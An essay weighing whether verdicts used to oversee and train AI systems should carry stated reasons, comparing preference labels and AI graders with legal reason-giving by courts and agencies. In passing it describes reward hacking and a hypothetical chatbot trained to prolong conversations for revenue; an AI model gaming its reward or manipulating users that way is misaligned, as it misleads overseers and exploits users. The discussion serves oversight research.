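# Should AI oversight signals state reasons or only verdicts?

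## Verdicts, reasons and the ways AI systems are overseen

An oversight signal is any judgment that an overseer makes about an AI system's conduct in order to train, permit, block, correct or certify it. The overseer may be a person, an institution or another AI model. Most oversight signals are bare verdicts, such as a score out of ten, a choice between two answers, or "allow" or "deny". An overseer could also attach a reason, which is a statement of the grounds for the verdict. People disagree about whether overseers should have to do so. Some would require reasons, others prefer bare verdicts, and others would ask for reasons only under set conditions.

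The question closely resembles an old one in law. Some officials must explain their decisions or have them overturned in court, while others, such as jurors, announce only an outcome. A reason-giving requirement exists where the law treats a decision as incomplete or invalid until its maker states reasons.

### Who judges, and who receives the judgment

The most familiar oversight signal is the preference label. A language model produces two answers to the same query, and an annotator, often a paid worker with limited instructions, marks the better one. A training program receives the record of that choice but not the annotator's reasons.

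An annotator's reasons can matter a good deal. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who feels tired and has trouble concentrating. One answer tells the user to relax and get some sleep. Another tells the user to see a doctor at once and mentions depression, diabetes and a brain tumour. Which answer the annotator prefers depends on whether they care most about accuracy, referring people to experts or keeping a patient calm. These aims are all respectable, but they conflict here. The label shows which answer the annotator chose but not which aim decided the choice.

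Human labels are expensive and slow to collect, so developers increasingly use an AI grader, a language model that writes an assessment of an answer and then gives a verdict. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) credits this substitution with making it practical to collect preferences at scale. Some graders work from written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, where the grading model uses one principle drawn from a list each time it compares two answers. An AI grader's assessment looks like reasons, but in the standard arrangement only the final verdict reaches the training program.

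Approval of an agent's action works differently. An agent is an AI system that does things, such as running commands or sending emails. Before a risky step, the software pauses and asks the user, or a monitoring program, to allow or deny it. The answer goes to both the software, which carries out or blocks the step, and the agent, which has to choose what to do next. A bare "denied" gives the agent little indication of whether the overseer wants it to look for another route, ask for wider permission or drop the task.

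In a pre-release audit, the developer's own safety staff or outside testers check a finished model for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour. They report to the executives who decide on release, and sometimes also to a regulator or the public. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment*, separate training a system on feedback from gathering evidence afterwards about whether the training worked. Audits gather such evidence, although a bad result can send developers back to train again. An audit typically ends in a written report, so its verdict tends to come with an explanation. Auditors write at length about a handful of models, whereas annotators make thousands of judgements without explaining them, so the amount of explanation roughly falls as the number of verdicts rises.

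### How a verdict becomes training

A single preference label does very little. Developers collect a large number of them and use them to train a reward model, a second model whose only job is to score new answers. The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which assumes that each answer has a hidden quality and that the answer of higher quality wins more often, the more so the wider the gap:

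P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

P(A preferred to B) is the probability that an overseer marks answer A as better than answer B. r(A) and r(B) are the single-number scores that the reward model gives the two answers. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A score difference of zero gives 0.5, and a large positive difference gives a value close to 1.

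Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 2.0 and answer B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the reward model predicts that an overseer will choose A about 82 times in 100. After the overseer chooses, the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to that choice. The penalty is about 0.20 if the overseer chose A and about 1.70 if the overseer chose B. The program then adjusts the reward model to shrink the penalty, making a small correction for an expected choice and a much larger one for an unexpected one.

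The formula has no term for reasons. The training program receives a query, two answers and a label showing which one the annotator preferred. If one annotator chose A because it was accurate and another chose A because it was polite, their labels are identical and so are the corrections that follow. Over many comparisons, the reward model can learn only what the preferred answers have in common, which may be length or a confident tone. This creates a risk of reward hacking, which Ji and colleagues describe as performing well on the measure but falling short by human standards.

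Buyl and colleagues tried to recover some of the information missing from labels. They compared annotators' choices in two public sets of safety labels with explicit principles, and found that annotators often used their discretion arbitrarily. Reward models fine-tuned on human labels could closely match the annotators' priorities, but language models trained against such reward models did not reliably do so. The researchers judged arbitrariness only against the principles they tested. An annotator who went against those principles may have had a good reason that the principles didn't cover, and we can't tell from the data.

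Once the reward model exists, reinforcement learning uses it to train the language model. In one widely used form, the language model writes a group of answers to the same query and the reward model scores each one. For example, four answers might score 1, 3, 4 and 8, an average of 4. Training then makes the answer that scored 8 more likely and the answers that scored 1 and 3 less likely, in proportion to their distance from the average. It does not push the answer that scored 4 in either direction. If all four had scored the same, the model would have learned nothing from that query, however good or bad the answers were. Developers usually also limit how far the model can drift from an earlier version of itself.

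In this simple form, the push applies to the whole answer, so a pointless aside in the best answer gets the same boost as the sentence that earned the score. Other designs change how the signal is used more than what it contains. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the labelled pairs. Process supervision has annotators score every step of a chain of reasoning, which shows where something went wrong, but it too discards the annotators' words. Tayal and colleagues order training methods by how much language they keep, from methods that keep a whole critique (written feedback on a particular answer) to preference labels, which they treat as the maximum compression.

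### The overseer's reasons and two things that resemble them

Suppose a coding agent asks permission to delete a folder, and the overseer refuses. The refusal is a verdict. The overseer might also give a reason for it by explaining that the folder holds the only copy of last year's invoices.

The company may also have a standing rule that agents do not delete files without a backup, and whoever drafted it may have written down the rationale, which is that nobody can undo a deletion. This rationale covers every case under the rule and existed before the agent asked about any folder, so it cannot explain why the overseer thought this particular folder had no backup. If the overseer was wrong about that, they misapplied the rule, even if the rule itself is well justified.

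The agent may also give its own account of its conduct, for instance that the deletion would free up disk space. Researchers study such accounts, including the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer, because they may reveal how a model arrived at an action. But the agent's account is part of the conduct under review, and whether it is honest or misleading does not affect the quality of the overseer's explanation.

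The boundaries can blur. An AI grader is itself a model, but what it writes about an answer counts as an overseer's reason because it supports a verdict on somebody else's output. If a second grader checks the first, the same text becomes conduct under review. Reasons for verdicts also tend to grow into rules. The legal theorist Schauer (2009) points out in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* that a reason is almost always broader than the decision it supports. A doctor who says she prescribed a statin because the patient had high cholesterol has said something about every patient with high cholesterol. Likewise, an overseer who refuses a deletion because no second copy exists has said something about every other folder without a second copy.

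### Where law asks for reasons

American law rarely requires officials, even judges, to give reasons for their decisions. According to Kochan (2026), in *The Declaration of Independence as Kindling the American Culture of Reason-Giving*, Congress and the courts have no general legal duty to do so, and for the most part neither does the president. Judges explain their decisions largely by custom. Entrikin (2019), in *Global Judicial Transparency Norms*, finds few if any formal rules for how the US Supreme Court issues its opinions.

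Administrative agencies are the main exception. When an agency makes a rule, the Administrative Procedure Act requires it to publish a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. Deeks's *Secret Reason-Giving* describes how the courts built on that phrase. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court required an agency to examine the relevant data and show a rational connection between the facts it found and the choice it made. The agency must also address contrary evidence. Courts strike down a rule that lacks an acceptable reason, and the agency cannot defend it later with a better argument, because a court may uphold an agency's action only on the grounds the agency relied on when it acted. Kochan reports that inadequate reasons are the most common ground on which courts strike down agency decisions.

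Schauer finds that courts give reasons in the typical appellate opinion and in many substantial rulings by trial judges, but almost nowhere else. Jurors do not explain their verdicts, and courts typically forbid them to. A trial judge who rules on an objection to testimony says "sustained" or "overruled" without giving a reason. In its term beginning in October 2006, the Supreme Court received 8,922 petitions for review and decided 73 cases with full opinions. It turns away nearly all the rest with a single sentence.

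Appeals courts also issue summary affirmances, which let the lower court's decision stand with little or no explanation. Workload is a major reason. According to Schauer, the number of federal appeals rose by 110 percent between 1986 and 2008, while the number of appellate judges rose by 15 percent. *Downright Indifference* (2020) examines one week of rulings by the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, against people who had no lawyer. In 48 of 69 appeals, the court either adopted the lower court's reasons or simply found "no error". One week at one court is a small sample, but Katz and Zamir, in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, also observe that many judicial decisions come without detailed reasons or without any. *Within the Sound of Silence* describes strong criticism of the Supreme Court for increasingly issuing orders without explanation on its "shadow docket".

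European law requires reasons in somewhat different cases. In *Taxquet v. Belgium*, the European Court of Human Rights held that a jury verdict without reasons does not violate the right to a fair trial if other safeguards let the accused understand the conviction. Belgium and France nevertheless changed their laws to require reasons for jury verdicts. Laffranque (2018), a judge on the European court, notes in *(Just) Give Me a Reason …* that the court lets a superior court dismiss an appeal with only summary reasoning.

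An annotator who labels answers looks much more like a trial judge ruling on objections than like an appellate judge, because the annotator makes many small decisions. But a judge's mistaken ruling spreads slowly, through later cases in which other judges can correct it. Buyl and colleagues stress that annotators' choices take effect across millions of conversations at once after developers train a model on them and release it.

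### What reasons are supposed to do

Lawyers claim that giving reasons has many benefits, and three of them apply most directly to AI oversight. One is discipline, because an overseer who must write down the grounds for a verdict has to think about them and may discover that there are none. Katz and Zamir describe the expectation in law that judges will be more deliberate and more faithful to legal norms if they have to write down their reasons and may have to answer for them.

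Reasons are also supposed to guide others in later cases. Sherwin writes in the *University of Chicago Law Review* that modern judges openly state principles or reasons from which others can deduce future outcomes. For an AI system, those others include the next annotator, the next grader, and the model in training if the training method can use written feedback.

Finally, reasons make a decision easier to challenge. Deeks notes that a losing party who knows why a judge ruled against them can decide whether an appeal is worthwhile, and the higher court has reasoning to review. The counterparts in AI oversight are a user whose agent an overseer has blocked and an auditor trying to work out why a grader keeps passing bad answers.

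A reason can serve some of these functions without serving the others, though people often treat them as one. HeraldNet's opinion piece *Supreme Court majority must show its work in rulings* covers all of them in a few sentences, as if giving reasons always served them together. An overseer who writes out a reason and then deletes it may still have judged more carefully, though nobody else can learn from the reason or contest it. A correct explanation that the overseer made up after the fact could teach a model something useful but mislead an auditor who wants to know what actually decided the case.

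## The case for requiring reasons

The legal argument for reasons that applies most directly to AI is about how giving reasons affects later decisions. Schauer made it in "Giving Reasons" (*Stanford Law Review*, 1995) and restated it in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*. He was writing about courts, but the argument applies to any decision-maker who will face more cases, and an AI overseer may face thousands.

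### What a reason commits its giver to

Schauer starts from the point that a reason is broader than the decision it supports, as the doctor's remark about statins was. So a court that gives a reason announces something like a rule, even if it didn't intend to. In 1954 the US Supreme Court held that the segregated schools of Topeka, Kansas, were unconstitutional because separate schools are inherently unequal, and that reason applied to every segregated public school in the country.

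Because a reason is general, giving one commits the speaker to applying it in other cases. Schauer imagines telling a friend that he gives to Oxfam because it feeds starving children in Africa. The friend asks whether he will also give to another charity that does the same. Schauer can still refuse, since the other charity may differ in some way that matters, or he may be out of money. But he now owes the friend an explanation, which he would not have owed if he had only mentioned giving to Oxfam. The commitment is provisional, because a strong enough opposing consideration can defeat it. Similarly, a lawyer who can point to a court's own words has an advantage, because the opponent has to explain why those words should not decide the case.

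Schauer compares giving reasons to promising to explain why a reason stated in one case should bind in the next. Promises bind because it is wrong to lead people to rely on you and then take away what they relied on, and people rely on a court's stated reasons in much the same way. They also notice when a court abandons those reasons. In *Shelley v. Kraemer*, the Supreme Court refused to let state courts enforce private agreements that kept homes from buyers of certain races, reasoning that private discrimination becomes the state's own action once its courts enforce it. That reason would also cover a racist condition in a will, or a property owner who has the police remove trespassers out of racial hostility. The Court did not apply it that broadly in later cases, and Schauer cites *Shelley* as a much-discussed example of what lawyers mean by an "unprincipled" decision.

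Suppose a user asks an AI system how much of a common painkiller to take. The system gives a dose, and a grader marks the answer down "because it gave a dosage without asking the patient's age". Without the reason, the record would show only a score of 3 out of 10 for one answer about one drug. The reason also applies to answers about other drugs, such as antihistamines and cough syrup, including future answers.

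Suppose that the next day the same grader sees an answer that gives a dose of cough syrup, again without asking about age. The grader can mark it down too, or explain why this case is different, perhaps because the user had already mentioned being 34 or was a pharmacist checking the standard adult dose. The grader might also decide that yesterday's reason was too broad and replace it with a better one. But if the grader gives the answer a 9 without comment, anyone with both records can ask why the patient's age stopped mattering. If the records held only a 3 and a 9, nobody would know to ask that, because the two answers differ in dozens of ways and any of them might explain the gap.

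The grader also has to choose how broad a reason to give. Age matters because children and many older people need different doses from other adults, so the grader could have written that the answer "gave a dosage without asking about facts that change the safe dose", which also covers weight, pregnancy, kidney disease and other medicines. A still broader version, "gave advice without asking about facts that affect its safety", would apply even to a question about rewiring a socket. Schauer describes the same choice in *Griswold v. Connecticut*, where the Supreme Court struck down a state ban on contraceptives. The Court based its decision on a right to privacy, which lawyers could then cite in cases unrelated to contraception. A broader reason gives more guidance, but it also commits the overseer in more unseen cases, a drawback that opponents of the requirement stress.

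Supporters want reasons required precisely because a stated reason binds the annotator in later cases. An annotator who will have to apply a reason again has a motive to check that it is the real objection before writing it down. The developer can also use stated reasons to find inconsistent overseers. If an answer was rejected for giving a dose without asking about age, the developer can search for every other answer that did the same and see which ones passed.

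### Opinions that "won't write"

Supporters also claim that having to write reasons improves the decision being made, and they can cite judges' experience. In *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric*, Wald (1995), a former chief judge of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., explains that judges read the briefs, hear argument, confer and agree on a result before one of them writes the opinion. She considers the writing the true test. She reports that it is not so unusual for the judge writing the opinion to change the rationale, or even the result, partway through because "it just won't write", meaning that the steps leading to the agreed result don't hold together on paper.

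Wald thinks this happens partly because the author of a published opinion knows she will have to answer for its logic and its effect on later law. Wald contrasts published opinions with unpublished decisions, which carry no weight as precedent and which courts often produce within hours or days. In the year to September 1994, federal appeals courts issued unpublished decisions in about 74 percent of the cases they decided on the merits. A bar committee once checked the unpublished decisions of Wald's own court against the court's written criteria for publishing, and questioned the choice not to publish in 40 percent of them.

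Heavy caseloads explain much of this, but Wald also saw judges leave decisions unpublished to avoid a public debate about what the law was. Some judges who would otherwise have dissented accepted a result they disliked so long as it did not become a precedent. Those judges evidently thought that a published reason would constrain somebody.

Schauer reads the phrase "will not write" less flatteringly, as a sign that even quite traditional judges begin with a sense of the right outcome and look for legal support afterwards. The discipline argument can survive this reading, because an opinion that won't write is one where the outcome came first and the search for support then failed. We would need to know how often the search fails, and how often the judge gives up the outcome when it does. We can't learn that from judges' recollections, but researchers have run experiments on it.

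The same thing could happen on a small scale in AI oversight. An annotator is about to prefer the longer of two medical answers but has to enter a reason. The annotator types "more thorough", looks again, and sees that the extra paragraph only repeats the one before it. If the form had required only a click, the annotator would have chosen the longer answer.

### Reasons that other people can accept

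Reasons might do some good even when the overseer's motives are bad. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, Elster (1995) studied constitution-writing assemblies from Philadelphia in 1787 to Eastern Europe after 1989. Groups in these assemblies pursued their own interests but tended to argue in public as if they had none. Large parties, which gain from majority voting, talked about the country's need for stable government, while small parties, which gain from proportional representation, talked about democracy and a broad range of voices. Elster points out that nobody would gain by appealing to the public interest if it never moved anybody, so he does not conclude that all such talk is fake.

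Elster calls the useful side of this the "civilizing force of hypocrisy". Stiglitz (2021), in *Empty Reasons?*, explains it as people adapting their preferences to reasons that others may accept. A hypocrite needs a respectable argument, and has to drop or trim any proposal that lacks one. Schauer's point about commitment also applies. A small state that defends its share of the votes in the name of equality gives its opponents an argument they can use against it later.

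Suppose a company wants its chatbot to keep people talking because long conversations earn more money. It can instruct annotators to prefer whichever answer invites a reply, and the training data will record only their choices. If every label needed a reason that users or a regulator might read, nobody would want to write "keeps the user talking", so annotators would write something like "helps the user explore the question". That would be hypocritical, but the company would then have to explain why its annotators also preferred the chatty answer when the user only wanted a phone number.

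All of this depends on an audience, but Elster's own history suggests that an audience can also do harm. The Philadelphia delegates met in secret, and James Madison later said that members who had committed themselves in public would have felt bound by consistency to keep their positions. In the French assembly of 1789, which debated in public, speakers always appealed to the public interest, but many spoke and voted against their convictions out of fear. Elster recommended private committees and public plenary sessions. This suggests a similar compromise for AI oversight. Reasons that nobody outside the company ever reads will do little to civilize anyone, but if the company publishes every first draft, overseers may defend verdicts that they would otherwise have quietly corrected.

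### Power without elections

Another argument concerns legitimacy. Employers can fire people or cut their pay, and voters can remove politicians. Stiglitz observes that these controls don't work well on federal judges or many civil servants, who face no elections, are very hard to fire, and receive pay that barely depends on how well they do the job. They do, however, have to explain most of their important decisions.

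Wald says much the same about her own profession. She says judges write opinions partly to shore up their "arguably shaky authority" to tell elected leaders what to do, and partly because people have a right to expect the law to apply to everyone alike, which nobody can check without knowing why judges decided each case as they did. She allows that a court might do justice in an individual case without giving reasons, but she does not believe that hundreds of judges could treat millions of people consistently with no permanent record of the reasons for their decisions.

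The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw extends the argument to administrators, claiming that reasons make the power of unelected officials legitimate in a democracy. *Reasoned Administration* (Mashaw 2007) compares the United States with the European Union, where Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights gives every person a right to good administration, including a duty on officials to give reasons for their decisions. In American law, Mashaw places the right to obtain reasons alongside the rights to a fair hearing and to access government information. Citizens cannot vote unelected officials out, but they can at least examine and dispute the reasons these officials give.

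Like tax officials, the people who oversee AI systems are unelected, and their verdicts shape the answers that millions of people get. Someone dissatisfied with a chatbot can switch to another, which isn't possible with a tax authority. But someone whose benefits claim an agency has handed to an AI system can't switch either, because the agency chose the system.

The argument applies less well to AI graders than to people. Stiglitz lists three ways reasons may restrain officials: they prompt more careful thought, they let a reviewer find fault and impose a penalty, and they put the official's reputation at stake. An AI grader has no career or reputation to protect. Requiring graders to give reasons would have to work either by improving the grader's judgment as it writes, or through people who check the reasons and can replace the grader.

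### One label, many principles

In the arguments from law, reasons serve mainly as a check on the overseer. In AI, a model also learns from the overseer's label. As with the answers to the tired user, that label fits several principles at once, including some that conflict with each other. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a real entry from HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which annotators explained their choices.

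A user writes a nonsense message, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one answer, the AI apologizes, says it doesn't speak that language, and asks the user to rephrase in English. In the other, it begins by saying it is there to help and have respectful conversations, then says it doesn't understand the words "flurk" and "glooben" and asks for more context. The annotator preferred the answer that named the words.

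The annotator called both answers polite and preferred the winner only slightly, because its tone was more open and accommodating and suited a message that might have been playful. The annotator found the losing answer "a little snarky" and the request to rephrase in English dismissive. Most people who saw only the choice would probably attribute it to detail, which the annotator's note hardly mentions. The winning answer is longer, describes what it is for, and identifies exactly which words caused the trouble.

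The two explanations would produce very different models. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. A model that learned to value detail will rank a paragraph on Canberra above the one-word answer, while a model that learned to avoid a dismissive tone has no reason to rank either higher. If the user instead asks a basic question about fractions, and the choice is between a long, condescending answer and a short, kind one, the two models will rank the answers in opposite orders, even though both agree perfectly with the annotator about the flurk.

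More labels alone may not show why annotators chose as they did. A method called Inverse Constitutional AI tries to infer their reasons from the labels. A language model guesses principles that could explain the choices, and the method keeps those that best predict choices across the whole dataset. This weeds out explanations that fit only a few cases, but it has trouble separating qualities that tend to occur together. If the considerate answers in a dataset are usually also the longer ones, "be considerate" and "be detailed" will predict the labels about equally well, and the difference will show only in cases where the two principles favor different answers. Bell and colleagues use the annotators' written reasons to tell such explanations apart, and the people they surveyed preferred the resulting principles.

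Bell and colleagues assume that an annotator's note accurately describes what decided the choice. They also acknowledge that written reasons leave a gap, because annotators write about the faults they come across and will seldom mention a principle that a model already follows or a danger that rarely comes up in ordinary use. The notes in HelpSteer2 are mostly about whether an answer was direct and correct. When a separate survey asked people what values AI should follow in general, they brought up safety, fairness and tone far more often. Bell and colleagues therefore use both the notes and the survey. Even a strict rule requiring reasons for verdicts would not collect every principle a developer needs.

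### Training data as precedent

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo argues that judging and AI alignment have the same structure. Caputo starts from a simple picture in which a judge with a new case looks for the pattern in earlier decisions and extends it. For a model, the training data serves as precedent, the user's prompt is the new case, and the answer is a kind of holding, the legal term for what a court decides. Past patterns can allow more than one outcome, and then something else has to guide the choice. This might be justice or policy for the judge, and the values that developers try to instil for the model.

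In Caputo's account, a judge finishes deciding a case by giving reasons, which inform anyone who later uses the case as precedent. Training a model on preference labels is like giving it the outcomes of many past cases without the written opinions.

Stated reasons can help people apply past decisions to new cases. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (Caputo, 2024) retells an example from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, in which a town forbids vehicles in its park and somebody has to decide what counts as a vehicle. Suppose the town has already turned away a car and a bicycle, and a child arrives on a tricycle. The two refusals alone don't settle whether to let the tricycle in, since it has wheels like the others but is much slower. If the town said it refused them because fast-moving things cause accidents, the tricycle can go in. Caputo also reports an opposing view from the legal scholar Cass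 Sunstein, who holds that the justification for a decision matters less than the decision itself, because people who disagree about principles can often agree about a case.

Buyl and colleagues use the term "alignment discretion" for the latitude annotators have in deciding which answer is better. They accept that some discretion is unavoidable, but they object to how little anyone examines it. Annotators exercise it in countless small choices that nobody reviews, and a choice recorded without reasons gives little guidance on how to judge the same answer in different words.

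The researchers fear that developers will build unexamined value judgments into systems and then struggle to audit or revise those judgments after release. They also warn of "alignment-washing", in which a developer follows alignment procedures only superficially and gives the false impression that its system is ethical. At worst, they write, the process could become a "kangaroo court" that makes arbitrary judgments without principled reasoning.

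To remedy this, they propose more statistical measurement of the kind they carried out on the safety labels, and they do not ask for a written reason with every label. Supporters of requiring reasons can welcome these measurements and still want reasons, because the measurements cannot supply them.

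## The case for bare verdicts

Opponents of requiring reasons doubt that an overseer's stated reason is connected to the verdict, though supporters mostly assume it is. They also argue that a stated reason commits an overseer in cases nobody has considered, that people who agree on an answer may never agree on why, and that explaining takes time overseers could spend checking results. Most people who made these arguments were writing about judges, officials or everyday moral life, and few wanted decision-makers to withhold their reasons all the time.

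### The hunch and the opinion

In 1929 Joseph Hutcheson, a federal trial judge in Texas, published an article about how he decided cases. After going through all the material, he brooded over it and waited for a hunch that connected the question to a decision. He worked out the orderly argument afterwards, when he wrote the opinion. Hutcheson didn't apologize for this, and he thought good judges generally worked the same way.

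Jerome Frank, a lawyer who later became a federal appeals judge, took up the idea in *Law and the Modern Mind* (1930). He argued that people, including judges, usually begin with a conclusion and then look for premises to support it. Frank and Hutcheson belonged to legal realism, a movement of American lawyers who thought formal rules explained much less of what courts do than published opinions suggest. If the rules are loose enough, a competent judge can write a respectable opinion for either side. A reader then learns what the judge could defend, but perhaps very little about what led the judge to the decision.

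Psychologists later made similar claims about people in general. Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that moral judgments come mostly from quick intuitions, and that reasoning usually starts when people have to explain themselves to others. He compared the person reasoning to a lawyer defending a client. In one of his studies, people read a story about incest between adult siblings and condemned what the siblings did. Many still did so after the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled out the harms they had mentioned. Some said they couldn't explain why it was wrong but knew that it was.

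Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed in 2011 that human reasoning evolved for arguing. On their theory, people reason to persuade others and to judge what others tell them, and reasoning works less well as a private tool for finding the truth. This would explain why people accept weak arguments for their own side but are much pickier about everyone else's.

Suppose an annotator prefers one of two answers mainly because it sounds confident, and the form asks for a reason. The annotator would probably type "more accurate", and might believe it. This is rationalization, or giving acceptable grounds for a verdict reached on other grounds, knowingly or not. Dyevre, in *Understanding Constitutional Reasoning*, points out that the reasons that justify an action are independent of the reasons that motivated it. The two may coincide, but people often give the reasons they expect others to accept.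 A developer who believes the annotator's note will think the annotator checked the facts. A bare label would have given the developer less information, but it would not have created that false impression.

Even so, the realists' views fit poorly with a preference for bare verdicts. In a 1948 opinion, Frank urged trial judges to use special verdicts more often. In these, jurors answer specific questions about the facts. He disliked the ordinary jury verdict because it hid how the jury had reached its result. Someone who suspects that decisions rest on hidden grounds may well want more disclosure.

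Reasons can also be useful under Mercier and Sperber's theory. They cite experiments with a card-turning logic puzzle that only around one person in ten solves alone. Most groups solve it once the members start arguing, because people who miss the flaws in their own arguments can see them in other people's. If the theory is right, written reasons should help when somebody reads them and objects, and do little good if nobody reads them. In Haidt's model, too, other people's reasons can change a person's intuitions. None of these theories can be used to determine how often an overseer's stated reason is false, which requires experiments on rationalization.

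### Cases the overseer never considered

Supporters of stating reasons see a benefit in the fact that a reason binds its author later. Schauer, whose account they rely on, recognized that this is also a drawback. A decision-maker sees one case and knows little about the next thousand, but giving a reason means taking a position on all of them. "Do Cases Make Bad Law?", his 2006 article, adds that judges tend to treat the case before them as typical even when it is odd or unusually vivid. A rule they build around it may then fit most other cases badly.

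A stated reason can apply to more cases than the decision-maker intended, as happened in *Bush v. Gore*. In 2000 the US Supreme Court stopped Florida's recount of the presidential vote, partly because counties were judging ballots by different standards. Counties across the country use different voting machines and procedures, so the same reason could have been used to challenge many other elections. The majority tried to prevent this by writing that its consideration was "limited to the present circumstances", and critics objected that a court can't announce a principle and then decline to apply it to other cases. An unexplained order would have avoided the contradiction, but few people would have accepted one that decided who became president.

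An AI overseer can give a reason that is broader than the actual objection. Suppose a user asks whether mould in the bedroom is grounds for ending a lease, and the AI system says yes. A grader marks the answer down "because it gave legal advice without telling the user to see a lawyer". The grader's actual concern was that the answer ignored differences between states' rules. But a model that learns from the written reason may start recommending lawyers to people who only want to know where to pay a parking ticket.

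Cohen (2015) argues in *When Judges Have Reasons Not to Give Reasons* that giving reasons is important but often conflicts with guidance, sincerity and efficiency, so judges have to balance it against them. Giving reasons can weaken guidance because a court that offers five overlapping grounds for a ruling can leave lower courts less sure what to do than a court that states one plain rule. Sincerity can suffer when the only reasons a judge's colleagues will sign are ones the judge doesn't believe.

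In separate work on French immigration litigation, Cohen concluded, more sceptically, that giving reasons can rarely guarantee any particular value chosen in advance. How much reasons empower the people who receive them depends on how judges understand the task of giving them, which depends on the court's social setting. A judge who treats written reasons as a formality will presumably write reasons that do little for those people. *Within the Sound of Silence* also questions whether reasons are always desirable, and proposes that courts be more deliberate about when they provide them, which is a much weaker position than recommending silence in general.

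Schauer's own account partly answers this argument, since it treats the commitment as provisional. The grader can replace the reason about lawyers with a narrower one, "ignored that the law on leases varies by state", and the developer can search for answers that the broader reason affected.

A more important reply is that silence protects an AI overseer much less than it protects a court. When the Supreme Court turns away a petition without comment, lower courts are not supposed to draw any lesson from it. But an unexplained label still changes how the reward model scores similar answers. If the lease answer loses to a longer and more cautious one, the reward model may learn to give higher scores to length or caution everywhere. The overseer's verdict therefore affects unseen cases with or without a reason, and a written reason at least gives someone a chance to notice that it is too broad.

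### Agreeing on the answer but not the grounds

People often agree on a result without agreeing on why it is right. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, describes how participants in legal disputes agree on an outcome and on fairly narrow explanations for it without settling fundamental principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. For example, people can vote for the same law protecting endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, because they worry about the stability of ecosystems, or because they hope an obscure plant will turn out to contain a medicine. Sunstein thinks such agreements promote social stability and let people with different convictions show each other respect.

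Annotators can agree on a verdict without agreeing on the reasons for it. Suppose a user wants help with a furious email to a landlord about a broken boiler, and three annotators compare two drafts. All three prefer the draft that is firm but polite. One thinks politeness is more likely to get the boiler fixed, another thinks an AI system shouldn't help people insult each other, and the third noticed that the ruder draft misquotes the lease. The developer can use their unanimous label at once. If the annotators first had to agree on a reason, they would have to debate whether AI systems should ever help with insults, which they don't need to settle to choose between these two emails.

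Agreement on principles is also of limited use. Nearly everyone accepts that an AI system should be helpful and avoid harm, but people who accept both still disagree about particular answers.

A panel's majority views can even contradict its verdict. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager studied this problem, now known as the doctrinal paradox, in courts with several judges. Suppose an answer should pass only if it is both accurate and safe, and three overseers vote as follows.

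| Overseer | Accurate? | Safe? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| Second | Yes | No | Fail |
| Third | No | Yes | Fail |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Fail |

The answer fails by two votes to one, even though two of the three overseers think it is accurate and two think it is safe. If the panel had to publish a majority view on each question, its reasons would support the opposite verdict. A panel that publishes only its verdict doesn't have to resolve this conflict.

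Judges face related difficulties when they write opinions together. *Judicial Sincerity*, an essay in the *Virginia Law Review*, describes critics' objections that judicial candor erodes collegiality, makes doctrine less clear and coherent, and encourages fractured opinions, in which judges who agree on the result write separately. The essay argues that these objections don't justify insincerity, and that judges owe the public sincere justifications because legal decisions need public justification.

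The people Sunstein describes do explain themselves, but narrowly, so his argument supports silence less than it first appears to. A developer could similarly ask each annotator for a short, specific reason for their own vote, without requiring a joint statement. From the notes on the landlord emails, the developer could see that the annotators are likely to split over a polite draft that misquotes the lease, which can't be seen from the unanimous label. In the table, the second overseer's note might describe a danger that the other two missed. The disagreement exists even if nobody writes it down, and a developer who sees only a two-to-one vote can't tell whether it was about accuracy, safety or both.

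### What explaining has cost American agencies

Reasons also take time. If an annotator needs 20 seconds to compare two short answers and another 40 to write a sentence about them, a fixed budget buys a third as many labels. A long-running dispute about this kind of burden concerns federal agencies, which have to defend their rules in court on the basis of the reasons they gave.

In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, McGarity (1992) argued that making rules had become so burdensome that agencies were looking for ways to avoid it, a problem lawyers call "ossification". In *Testimony of Thomas O. McGarity* (2013), he told a Senate subcommittee how far agencies' explanations had grown beyond the "concise general statement" in the statute. An agency must now respond to every substantive outside comment. Companies hire consultants and lawyers to attack each detail of a proposed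 rule, and the agency answers every attack for fear that a court will send the whole rule back over one it ignored.

McGarity's main example was the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which sets limits on dangerous substances at work. It issued standards for asbestos, vinyl chloride, benzene and other chemicals in its early years, slowed sharply in the 1980s and 1990s, and stopped issuing them in 2001. In August 2013 it proposed a rule on silica dust that it expected to save nearly 700 lives a year. Other agencies avoided rulemaking. The agency responsible for car safety largely stopped making new rules unless a statute required them, and recalled defective cars instead.

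In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) checked whether rulemaking in general had slowed. They collected the rules that the Department of the Interior proposed for public comment between 1950 and 1990, along with 2,718 final rules, and compared the years through 1975 with the years after. The department finished about 80 percent of its rules within 200 days of proposing them in the earlier period, but only about 40 percent in the later one. However, the share of proposals it completed barely changed, from 89 to 88 percent, and its yearly output of rules rose by more than half. They also found no clear sign that the department was replacing formal rules with press releases, orders or other informal statements.

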